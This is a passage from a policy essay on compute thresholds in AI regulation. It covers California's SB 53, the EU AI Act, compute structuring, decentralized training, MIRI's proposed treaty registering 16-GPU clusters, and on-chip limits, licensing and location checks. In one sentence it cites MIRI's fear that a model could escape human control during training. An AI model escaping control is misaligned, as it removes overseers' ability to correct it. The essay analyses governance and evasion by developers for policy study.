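| Executive Order 14110, foreign cloud customers | 10²⁶ operations on a qualifying cluster | Excluded | Revoked in January 2025 |
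| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Included | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Included | In force |

DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, is below all the thresholds for models. Meta's largest Llama 3 model is above the European threshold and below the American ones, and Grok 4 is above them all. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, October 2026) gives the same thresholds for the EU and California, and puts New York's at 10²⁶ as well.

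### The dispute over 10²⁵

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, adds that the company's count includes reinforcement learning, as the count under California's SB 53 does. Some of the world's most capable models may therefore not be "frontier models" under that law.

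Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported in October that a federal bill drafted by the company with that threshold was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the bill would eventually cover many startups. He puts the leading models at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026).

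Sacks has a point about startups. Harned cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, that a run of 10²⁵ operations cost $7 million to $10 million in about 2024. A well-funded startup can afford that. But legislators could exempt companies below a set revenue, as California did for its heaviest duties.

A lower threshold would also require regulators to look for smaller clusters. At the speed of Meta's H100s, 10²⁵ operations take about 2,900 GPUs for 100 days, and far more organizations can assemble 2,900 GPUs than 29,000.

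### Who reports the total

The European and Californian laws cover a training run on any number of machines, but officials depend mainly on the developer to tell them the run's total compute. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. SB 53 relies on developers to work out whether they are covered.

Anthropic's announcement suggests that outsiders are poor at estimating how much compute a training run used. Leading laboratories usually keep that figure secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish said that people had generally overestimated Anthropic's. If analysts misjudged one of the industry's most closely watched companies, they would have little chance of estimating the size of a run they didn't know about.

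California's legislators anticipated part of this problem. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. The law also protects employees who report violations, which helps more with a large company, where many people know about a training run, than with a small group that wants to keep one secret.

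### Split runs and split deposits

American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, so people who want to avoid a report sometimes make several smaller deposits. Banks call this structuring, and it is a crime in itself. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare it to compute structuring, in which a developer divides a training run into parts that each look too small to report.

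The comparison is inexact because a rule that counts the training run applies to the run's total compute. A developer who divides a run among several cloud providers owes the same reports, but a provider is less likely to notice the run. The comparison fits best where the law requires providers to report what they see, as the executive order's cloud provision would have done.

Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical". They reasoned from what cloud providers can measure and did not try out a detection system on real customers. Their conclusion depends on several assumptions:

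- Fewer than ten cloud providers can handle a frontier training run.
- The providers know who their customers are and record how much computing each one uses, without reading the customer's code or data.
- They share this information about large jobs with each other or with a central body.
- Developers want to finish within about 18 months.

The last assumption is about what counts as success. Seferis and Fist aim to make secret training take at least three years, by which time the frontier will have moved on. They do not expect to make it impossible. This delay is reassuring if the worry is that someone will secretly build the world's best model, but less so if all models above some fixed level of ability are dangerous, because a developer could still reach that level later.

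The assumption that providers share information is the furthest from being met. A provider can add up a customer's jobs on its own machines, but it cannot see what that customer runs with other providers. Seferis and Fist say providers already collect most of the necessary data and could exchange it under customer codes instead of names. They see the main obstacle as political, since the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate, though providers could begin voluntarily. Kryś and colleagues also think detection will be difficult unless providers share information, and judged in 2025 that work on identity checks and monitoring was moving too slowly.

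Sharing would have to cover fairly small jobs. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest that providers start paying attention at about 10²⁴, or roughly 290 H100s running for 100 days, because many small parts can add up to a large run. Many customers who rent that much are doing nothing the law covers, so the system would produce false alarms, which Seferis and Fist accept in order to miss fewer real cases.

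The assumption about the number of providers is also weaker than it looks. If a training run can be divided, the relevant providers include every company able to host part of it, and more companies can do that than can host the whole run.

Low-communication training is the most serious threat to detection. Seferis and Fist doubted that it would work at the frontier, partly because the experiments they knew of used models with up to a billion parameters and four servers. Covenant-72B, a model 72 times as large, has since been trained this way, though it is still far from the frontier. Their other argument has held up better. Even if nodes exchanged a thousandth as much data as usual, training a frontier model would still involve a large amount, and an ordinary training job doesn't need to exchange data with the outside world. They acknowledge that their approach would fail if the parts of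 a run could train almost independently, and that governments might then need checks built into the hardware.

### Dean Ball's objection

The policy writer Dean Ball objected to thresholds more broadly in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay he wrote for Hyperdimensional after the veto of SB 1047. He begins by arguing that as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies. If legislators raise it to spare them, they miss capable models, because developers also learn to get the same capability from less computing. He noted that within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks.

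Ball thought that spreading a run over several data centers, which he called decentralized training, makes the problem worse. If data centers have to identify only their biggest customers, everyone else can learn from the rule how to stay below its threshold. Ball did not expect leading companies to hide their runs, but he worried that others might. He also argued that the methods would keep improving because almost everyone in AI stood to gain from them. Large companies were short of power, universities had at most a few hundred GPUs each, and Chinese developers faced export controls.

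Ball conceded that nobody knew whether a run could span data centers with different owners or different kinds of chips. Developers have since done both, in INTELLECT-1 and Core Automation's run, though these were much smaller than frontier runs.

In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and colleagues agree that compute does not track every risk and that better algorithms can reduce how much of it a dangerous model needs. But they treat a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", which regulators should keep updating. A threshold is practical as a first filter because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, officials can verify it afterward, and most small companies and universities fall far below the line.

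The disagreement is only partial. Ball thought thresholds were reasonable for identifying what the largest companies would train in the next couple of years, but he objected to building lasting and costly regulation on them.

The filter argument works well for models that a threshold catches unnecessarily, since officials can look more closely and let them go, but it does not help with models that never reach officials. Anthropic's figures indicate that officials can miss a model even when nobody has divided its training run. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls each year to about a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, what takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. Regular updates to the threshold could keep up with this, but they would not help officials find a run that its developer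 had divided and not reported. So far there is better evidence for the problem of falling compute needs than for the problem of divided runs. In 2025 Kryś and colleagues were unsure how likely anyone was to try compute structuring.

Limits could also be based on measurements of the model instead of the run. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A laboratory would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. Such a limit would apply however the developer divided the work. But it would not count what the model gains from reinforcement learning, and under Pachocki's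 proposal each laboratory would apply the limit to itself.

### Runs with many contributors

All these laws assume that somebody is the developer. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The word "initiated" seems to fit an organizer such as Covenant AI, which started a run on other people's machines. But the person must also have "used, or intend[] to use" more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model, and an organizer may not count as using computing power that contributors supply. A contributor who supplies a twentieth of the computing power would not meet the condition unless the whole run exceeded 2 × 10²⁷ operations. On a narrow reading, then, a frontier model could have no frontier developer.

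If there was an organizer, a court would probably hold it responsible. But an organizer with revenues below $500 million would avoid the heaviest duties, and few startups earn that much.

The question is still hypothetical, because the largest internet runs have had identifiable organizers and used far too little compute to reach the legal thresholds. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the European threshold. Kryś and colleagues are more concerned about networks in which the nodes coordinate among themselves and check each other's work with cryptographic proofs. Such a network would offer "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". To halt the training, an order would have to reach enough of the contributors, perhaps in dozens of countries.

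Regulators would have another opportunity to act when someone used the finished model. The AI Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, so a company that offered the model there could be answerable for it even if nobody was answerable for the training. Running a model for many users also takes specialized hardware, most of which is in large data centers with known owners. Kryś and colleagues warn that regulators could lose this opportunity too, since developers are working on ways to run models over networks of scattered machines. They take no position on whether decentralized AI is good overall, and think that governments may not need to intervene if its models stay well behind the frontier and defenses against misuse improve.

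## A proposed treaty that would register small clusters

Current laws apply to training runs above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP and rely on developers to report them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and would not depend on trusting developers. Governments would have to find and register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, even if only a network connects its machines. None of the rules described so far covers clusters nearly this small.

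The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can do so safely. Reaching that point could take decades, and people could keep using existing AI models in the meantime. They acknowledge that governments lack the political will to adopt such a treaty today, and they describe many of its numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise.

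### Limits on training

The United States and China would lead the treaty organization at first, and each could veto its decisions. The rules for a training run would depend on its size:

- **Up to 10²² FLOP:** the developer needs no approval.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP:** the developer must report the run in advance and give the organization's staff access to its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
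- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** nobody may carry out the run. For further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10²³.

The organization could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

A model trained at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit with 20 tokens per parameter would have about 91 billion parameters, according to the formula C = 6ND. Covenant-72B used about half the limit, so the treaty would have allowed it under supervision. DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times the limit, and Meta's largest Llama 3 model used 38 times the limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025.

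Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms keep making models more capable for the same amount of computation. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Outsiders cannot measure a training run's total computation, so the proposed treaty relies on controlling the chips. Owners could keep their chips but would have to place them in registered facilities, where inspectors would check how the chips are used. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move them to shared sites and use them remotely.

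### Which machines form a cluster

The 2023 executive order counted machines together only if they were in a single data center and had fast links. The treaty's definition, which MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) quotes in full, requires only one of three things:

- The chips are in the same place.
- The links between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total.
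- The chips are "networked to perform workloads together".

The proposal sets the limit at 25 gigabits per second because that is slower than the links in AI data centers but faster than almost any internet connection elsewhere. Core Automation's link between its two distant sites carried exactly 25, so it would not have exceeded the limit, and INTELLECT-1's connections were slower still. But both runs would have met the third condition, because each run's machines trained one model together. So on paper, a developer gains nothing by dividing a cluster into smaller ones that work together.

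The definition also counts the computing power of any chips that someone could set up to train or run AI. It doesn't distinguish AI chips from other chips because Scher and colleagues see no clear boundary between them.

### Why 16 chips

The number comes mainly from the time that a cluster would need to reach the banned level.

1. An H100 has a top speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so 16 of them have a top speed of 1.58 × 10¹⁶.
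2. At 40 percent of that speed, about what Meta achieved with Llama 3, they perform 6.3 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second.
3. Dividing 10²⁴ by 6.3 × 10¹⁵ gives 158 million seconds, or five years.

Scher and colleagues more cautiously assume 8-bit numbers, which double the top speed, and 50 percent utilization. Together, these assumptions bring the time down to two years. DeepSeek's experience suggests this would be hard to achieve. Its H800s also worked mostly with 8-bit numbers, and at their useful speed, 16 chips would need almost six years. Two years is still a sensible assumption for a safety limit, because underestimating the time does less harm than overestimating it.

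The table uses the authors' assumptions. The last column shows how long they expect governments to take, once the treaty is in force, to register all clusters above each size.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registration expected by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
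| 1 | 32 years | Never |

Under this schedule, governments would register many clusters only shortly before those clusters could have finished a banned training run. The schedule also conflicts with the treaty's 120-day deadline for countries to locate and consolidate all covered clusters.

A lower threshold would lengthen the time to 10²⁴, but governments would have more trouble enforcing it. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 10,000 chips are relatively easy to find, but they are uncertain about those with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car, and satellites cannot identify a building by so small a load. Scher and colleagues nevertheless say the organization might have to lower the threshold to 8.

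Progress in algorithms would be a much bigger problem for the threshold. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, training that takes the equivalent of 16 H100s today will take about 5 next year and less than 1 in three years. Scher and colleagues accept this, and write that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring those might be impossible and would be wrong in any case.

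The treaty would restrict research as well as hardware. It would cover research on better training algorithms, more efficient AI chips, and decentralized training methods that could let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities. DiLoCo and many of its successors are already public, but restricting research on decentralized training could still slow further improvements.

Limits on chips alone would not stop this research. MIRI cites early work which found that about two-thirds of the AI innovations studied needed less computing speed than 16 H100s provide. But developers usually have to test an innovation at a larger scale before they rely on it, and the list of approved techniques would block such tests at registered sites.

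### Who owns this much hardware

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Very few individuals own that many, but MIRI says a well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about this size. Startups that train their own models may have one too. Military and intelligence agencies may also have one, and their computers can exceed the threshold without doing any AI work.

As chips get faster, it takes fewer of them to reach the threshold. Each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 rack is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so seven of them exceed it. A rack of 72 costs $3 million, so seven GPUs cost about $290,000. The owner of a single server with eight such GPUs would have to register it.

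Gaming hardware is further from the threshold. About 54 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 D gaming cards match 16 H100s in speed, so a hobbyist with one or two would not break the rules. Read literally, though, the definition would cover an internet café with 60 top-end gaming PCs, because the chips are in the same place.

### Small clusters that work together

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a study published by MIRI, Rahman (2026) found that unregistered small clusters could together exceed the proposed treaty's training limit. The treaty already prohibits this, but inspectors who found one small cluster might be unable to tell that it belonged to a larger group.

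Rahman recommends several remedies, starting with a threshold on memory as well as speed. Under the revised definition, a cluster also counts if its chips together have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory matters because methods such as DiLoCo require every node to hold a full copy of the model. MIRI estimates that with this change, a secret training run at the frontier would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many nodes, giving investigators more chances to find a node. These estimates are rough because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger scales.

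A second remedy is to track chips from the factory onward. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this feasible for new chips because few factories make them. Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced more than three-quarters of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

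In its verification post, MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the treaty's tracking. Even the lower number is large compared with the limit. As a single cluster, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours. Scattered chips would be less efficient, but they could run for much longer. The treaty therefore needs other ways to detect a secret project besides tracking chips. MIRI also expects the number of hidden chips to shrink as they wear out.

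Forensic accounting, another of Rahman's remedies, means searching financial records for signs of a hidden operation. Splitting a project among many sites does little to hide it from such a search because, as Kryś and colleagues point out, low-communication training does not reduce the computing power a developer needs. The developer must still pay for all the chips, and investigators can compare those payments with sales records and declared clusters.

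Whistleblowers could reveal what is missing from the records. The treaty would forbid retaliation against them and offer them asylum. This protection becomes more useful as a secret network grows, because more technicians have to install and maintain the machines, and any of them might report it.

Inspectors could then visit a suspected site within 24 hours. The treaty allows at most 20 such visits to a country each year, which is few if the suspected sites are small and numerous. Each visit also needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would probably make the other country suspicious, but it would not reveal what was inside the building.

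Koopmanschap and Barten compared this treaty with seven other proposals and asked which parts would stop working first as violations required less computation. They expect the search for hidden clusters to fail first. They think inspectors could keep control of registered chips and governments could keep new chips from disappearing. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, which is more than 600 times the treaty's threshold.

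### Mueller's objection

In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology rejects the idea that AI is a separate thing that governments can regulate. He argues that the term covers many different applications of machine learning, all of which run on a worldwide system of computers, networks, data and software. Primitive forms of AI have existed since digital computing began in the 1950s. Large machine-learning applications have been part of the internet since its rise and have raised the same public concerns that people now associate with chatbots.

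Mueller argues that if AI is a general function of distributed computing, governing AI as such "means total control of distributed computing". Mueller examined five proposals for governing AI and concluded that they would require authority over all four elements. Mueller would instead regulate specific applications, which would leave computing freer and more decentralized.

The MIRI treaty, which appeared after Mueller's 2024 paper, fits this description closely.

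| Element | What the treaty would control |
|---|---|
| Computing power | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, chip factories, and sales of AI chips |
| Networks | Machines at different sites that work together, and possibly the bandwidth between chips |
| Software | Training techniques, and research into better ones |
| Data | All the training data for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP |

The treaty would even require permission to sell countries outside it advanced chips not made for AI. The history of export controls also supports Mueller. In 2000, experts considering how to stop people from building clusters found that the necessary switches and software were ordinary goods that nobody could keep from spreading.

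Training a large model takes specialized hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and Scher and colleagues believe that only two or three of its plants can produce most AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. A government can watch these firms without supervising everyone who owns a computer. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) adds that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because officials can detect it, deny access to it and count it.

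The point made by Kryś and colleagues strengthens this reply. However cleverly home computers cooperated, they would need at least as much computing power as a data center to replace it, and most of the world's suitable computing power is in specialized chips. Controlling AI would require controlling home computers if a thousand of them were enough to replace a data center.

Mueller's objection is therefore too strong against a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which only a few companies can reach, but it is more convincing against this treaty. Scher and colleagues need to control small clusters and research because they expect the necessary computation to keep falling, and each fall would bring more general-purpose hardware under the rules. The supply of chips may also become less concentrated. Ansari warns that the period in which a few manufacturers make such controls practical is ending,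 and China is already building its own supply chain.

The two sides also disagree about the danger. Rules for specific applications can deal with an unfair hiring program or an unsafe medical device, but they apply when somebody uses a model. MIRI fears a model that could escape human control during training or soon after. The more seriously people take that possibility, the less adequate Mueller's alternative will seem and the more reason they will have to accept the treaty's controls.

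### The cost to universities and small companies

Supporters of compute thresholds usually argue that they impose little burden. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a threshold of 10²⁶ affects only a few companies, once or twice a year, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of what they spend on development.

That defense does not work at 10²² operations, which sixteen H100s can perform in one to three weeks. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rent would be about $6,000 to $14,000. A university group or startup planning such a run would have to submit its code and data, then wait for inspectors from two governments to arrive and approve the run, and the inspection could easily cost more than the computing.

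A low threshold also separates dangerous work from ordinary work poorly. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the computation needed for harmful uses of small models with that of typical academic and business projects. The computation needed for one academic experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. The paper concludes that thresholds low enough to block such misuse would significantly disrupt legitimate research and business. The MIRI treaty has a different purpose, but it would affect many of the same users.

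To ease the burden on owners, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy small clusters or subsidize the electricity at registered sites, and that owners could keep running existing models. They do not consider remote access a great hardship, since cloud customers already work that way. This is reasonable for a company that only needs computing time, but remote access would be harder on a laboratory that has connected its machines to its own instruments or that studies the hardware itself.

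The loss of privacy could be more serious. A hospital that trained a model on patient records might have to show those records to the treaty organization's staff. The treaty would require protections against copying and a log of who had access to the data, and inspectors could not take storage devices away. But it would also allow officials to interview AI researchers and monitor where they work.

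*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) avoids much of this by focusing on rules for computing that uses thousands of chips for months. It warns that checking smaller amounts of computing would require more precise methods and could intrude on small clusters and even consumer hardware. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the powers their treaty would create. They think the alternative is worse, because a company that succeeded in controlling a superintelligence might give a handful of people power that nobody could take back.

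### Countries that do not join

A pause by the leading countries would not last long without the rest of the world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

A country outside the treaty could easily exceed the low limit. A thousand H100s, which would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. Many countries could afford that. A run of this size would not be alarming by itself, since xAI used 500 times as much computation for Grok 4. The greater worry is that researchers outside the treaty would keep improving algorithms and chips, so that smaller and smaller clusters became dangerous. MIRI thinks a country with little computing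 power would need many years to overcome the members' advantage this way. It also worries that AI researchers would move to such countries, and that members would secretly do forbidden work there.

The treaty would deal with non-members mainly by barring members from selling them AI chips or the equipment to make them. Non-members' existing chips would gradually wear out. Some chips would still be smuggled in. Scher and colleagues believe smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, despite American export controls. But China would be a founding member of the treaty, which would remove the largest buyer of smuggled chips and give the coalition control of nearly all advanced chip production.

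MIRI's proposed treaty would also give countries that joined access to the members' computing clusters and help with the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out could face bans on their AI services and other trade restrictions. If a country seemed to be building superintelligence, the treaty would permit sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on its AI facilities.

The precedents are mixed. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. To prevent something similar, the AI treaty would require a country that left to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, but it is hard to see who could force the United States or China to do so. Military threats also work best against large data centers, which are easy to find. Scher and colleagues think attackers could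 probably shut these down without much collateral damage, even near cities. If a government spread its chips among universities and office buildings, its opponents would have to attack many small targets in buildings full of civilians.

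## Limits built into chips and their network links

The proposed treaty would depend on inspectors to find small clusters that work together. Another approach is to build the limit into the hardware, so that a chip can exchange data quickly only with certain other chips, or works only while its owner has a valid license. If the limit held, governments would have less need to search for clusters.

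### Transputers

Goodman and colleagues considered an early version of this idea in 1994, when they looked at the transputer, a microprocessor developed by the British company INMOS. Each transputer had serial links built in, whereas Intel's iPSC/860 used separate chips to carry messages between processors. A program used the same instructions to pass data within one transputer as between two, so software written for one ran unchanged on a whole network. A buyer could fit up to 32 transputers on a workstation board and join several hundred without much trouble.

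To sell transputers that buyers could not combine into a supercomputer, an exporter would have had to disable the links between them. Goodman and colleagues judged this impractical because the links were part of the chip and could be disabled only by physically isolating each transputer. They suggested instead using special boards on which the links ended before the edge connector, so that transputers could work with others on the same board but not with those on another board.

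The special boards would have restricted only buyers who had no other source of transputers. Manufacturers had already made more than a million of the chips and were selling over 250,000 a year. Ordinary transputer boards were also simple enough for Russian factories to make.

### The fixed set

In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and other researchers at RAND, an American research organization, proposed a limit similar to the special board but built into the chips. They called it a fixed set. As described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a manufacturer would assemble chips into pods, and each chip would exchange data quickly within its pod but only slowly with anything outside. A customer could buy many pods but would struggle to combine them to train one large model. The 2022 American export rule, by contrast, did not distinguish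 between a chip's links to its neighbors and its links to the rest of a cluster.

Each chip would have to confirm the identity of the chips it works with. It would also have to detect changes to its firmware (the basic software stored in a device) or chips added to the pod, and stop working if it found either. A looser version replaces the fixed list with an adjustable cap on the number of chips that can work together. A regulator could raise the cap for a trusted owner and lower it later.

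It is unclear which part of a cluster should enforce the limit. A network switch can detect only the devices attached to it, so it can't determine the size of the whole cluster. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all data leaving a chip and giving the decryption keys only to permitted groups of chips. AI companies might want this encryption anyway to help protect their models from theft. Nvidia's H100 already encrypts some of its traffic, but would probably need more circuits to encrypt the fast links between GPUs.

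Pods would still allow most everyday uses of AI. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a trained model can run efficiently on dozens to low hundreds of well-connected chips, and separate pods need to exchange very little data. The paper gives 128 chips as an example pod size. A strict bandwidth limit might rule out work with images or video, which needs more bandwidth than text.

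The same paper estimates that chips with built-in link limits are 3 to 5 years away and would have to replace existing hardware. Fixed pods are also hard to repair. At the failure rate Meta reported for 100,000 GPUs, a pod of 128 would have a failure about every ten days, and O'Gara and colleagues don't yet know how to let an owner replace a broken chip securely.

A data center could get a similar result sooner by arranging ordinary chips in pods and joining the pods with slow network equipment, while inspectors and cameras checked the connections. The 2025 paper estimates that this would take 1 to 2 years. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggested regulating the high-capacity switches that could join gaming cards and other chips with slow links. Experts told GAO in 2000 that governments could hardly control the sale of interconnect equipment, but inspectors inside a data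 center only have to check the equipment in use there.

### Seventy billion parameters over a slow link

The effect of a slow link depends on how often the pods exchange data. A model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 1.12 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 3 seconds at 400 gigabits per second (Gbps), the speed available to each GPU in Meta's Llama 3 cluster, and about 19 minutes at 1 Gbps.

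Suppose that the pods need 10 seconds to compute each update and that they wait while the data travels.

| Link between pods | Exchange | Time per exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbps | After every update | 2.8 seconds | 78% |
| 1 Gbps | After every update | 19 minutes | 0.9% |
| 1 Gbps | Every 500 updates | 19 minutes | 82% |
| 1 Gbps | Every 500 updates, at 4 bits per number | 4.7 minutes | 95% |

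If the pods exchange data after every update, the slow link makes training almost 90 times as long. If they exchange data every 500 updates, as in the first DiLoCo experiment, they compute for 83 minutes and then wait 19 minutes. They spend slightly more of their time computing this way than they would with ordinary training on the fast link. Low-communication training therefore removes most of the obstacle, though it lowers model quality.

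A regulator could set a much lower limit, such as 10 megabits per second. Each 16-bit exchange would then take 31 hours, and pods that exchanged data every 500 updates would compute only 4 percent of the time. The same link could carry about 300,000 tokens of text per second, at 4 bytes each, so a pod could still answer many written questions. But loading a new model of this size would also take 31 hours. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training while permitting other large-scale computing.

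Officials would also have to decide whether the limit applied to each chip or to the whole pod. Ansari mentions a proposed limit of 1 gigabyte per second on communication outside the pod, from a request for comments by the Bureau of Industry and Security. If it applied to each chip separately, the 128 chips in a pod could together send the 70-billion-parameter model in about a second, so combining links would get around the limit just as combining machines gets around a limit on single machines.

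Pods could also have limited memory. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes giving each pod only the memory, storage and outside bandwidth it needs to serve models up to a fixed size. Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, so a pod with little memory to spare could serve a model that it couldn't train by itself. The memory limit would make DiLoCo harder to use, because every node must hold the whole model. It would restrict reinforcement learning less, because most of that work is generating answers, which the pods are supposed to allow.

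### Registries, location checks and metered licenses

Other proposals would count or locate chips without limiting their links. O'Gara and colleagues expect progress in decentralized training to weaken these measures less than it weakens limits on links, because counting or locating chips does not depend on how the chips are connected.

A **registry** gives each advanced chip an identity number and records what happens to it from the factory to its destruction. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories made chips of the necessary generation in 2023, so new chips would be fairly easy to register. A government can use a registry to look up who is supposed to have a chip, but not to confirm that they still have it.

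**Location verification** would check where a chip is. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a reply signed with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 3,000 kilometers in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 1,500 kilometers away, half the round trip. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Slow internet connections make the location estimates less precise, which is a problem near the border of a restricted country.

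**Metered licensing** limits how much work a chip can do. A regulator issues a digital license for a set amount of computation on one chip. A meter in the chip counts the work, and when the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner gets another license. In RAND's version, an unlicensed chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. Intel already uses a similar approach commercially, selling some processors with features that customers must pay to unlock.

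If each license allowed 10²¹ operations, an H100 working at the speed Meta achieved would use one up in about 29 days. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would need 10,000 licenses, whether the chips were in one building or fifty. A regulator that issued all the licenses would know the total, whereas each cloud provider knows only what happens on its own machines. But a company that used its chips to answer customers' questions would need licenses too. The regulator would still have to find out which large users were training models and whether several small users were working together.

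### How ready the technology is

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware measures on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" measures exist at least as working prototypes, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Measures that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear way to be built.

| Measure | Rating |
|---|---|
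| Analysis of trade data to trace chips | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Location verification by software | Near-term |
| Location verification in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Metering of computation on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Licensing that can withstand a hostile government | Requires R&D |
| Limits on cluster size outside the chip | Near-term |
| Link limits inside the chip | Speculative |

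Ansari did not test any devices and took the more cautious view where published sources disagreed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of link limits inside the chip as medium, a more optimistic assessment than Ansari's.

Metering would take up little space on a chip. One design uses 10,000 small security blocks of 40,000 transistors each. The total of 400 million transistors is 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Development time is the greater difficulty. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, followed by 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

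On that schedule, the measures would take effect in five and a half to eight years. If the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, it would drop at least 400-fold before the new chips were widespread, and a mechanism designed around today's largest training runs might then apply to the wrong chips.

### Chip-security bills in Congress

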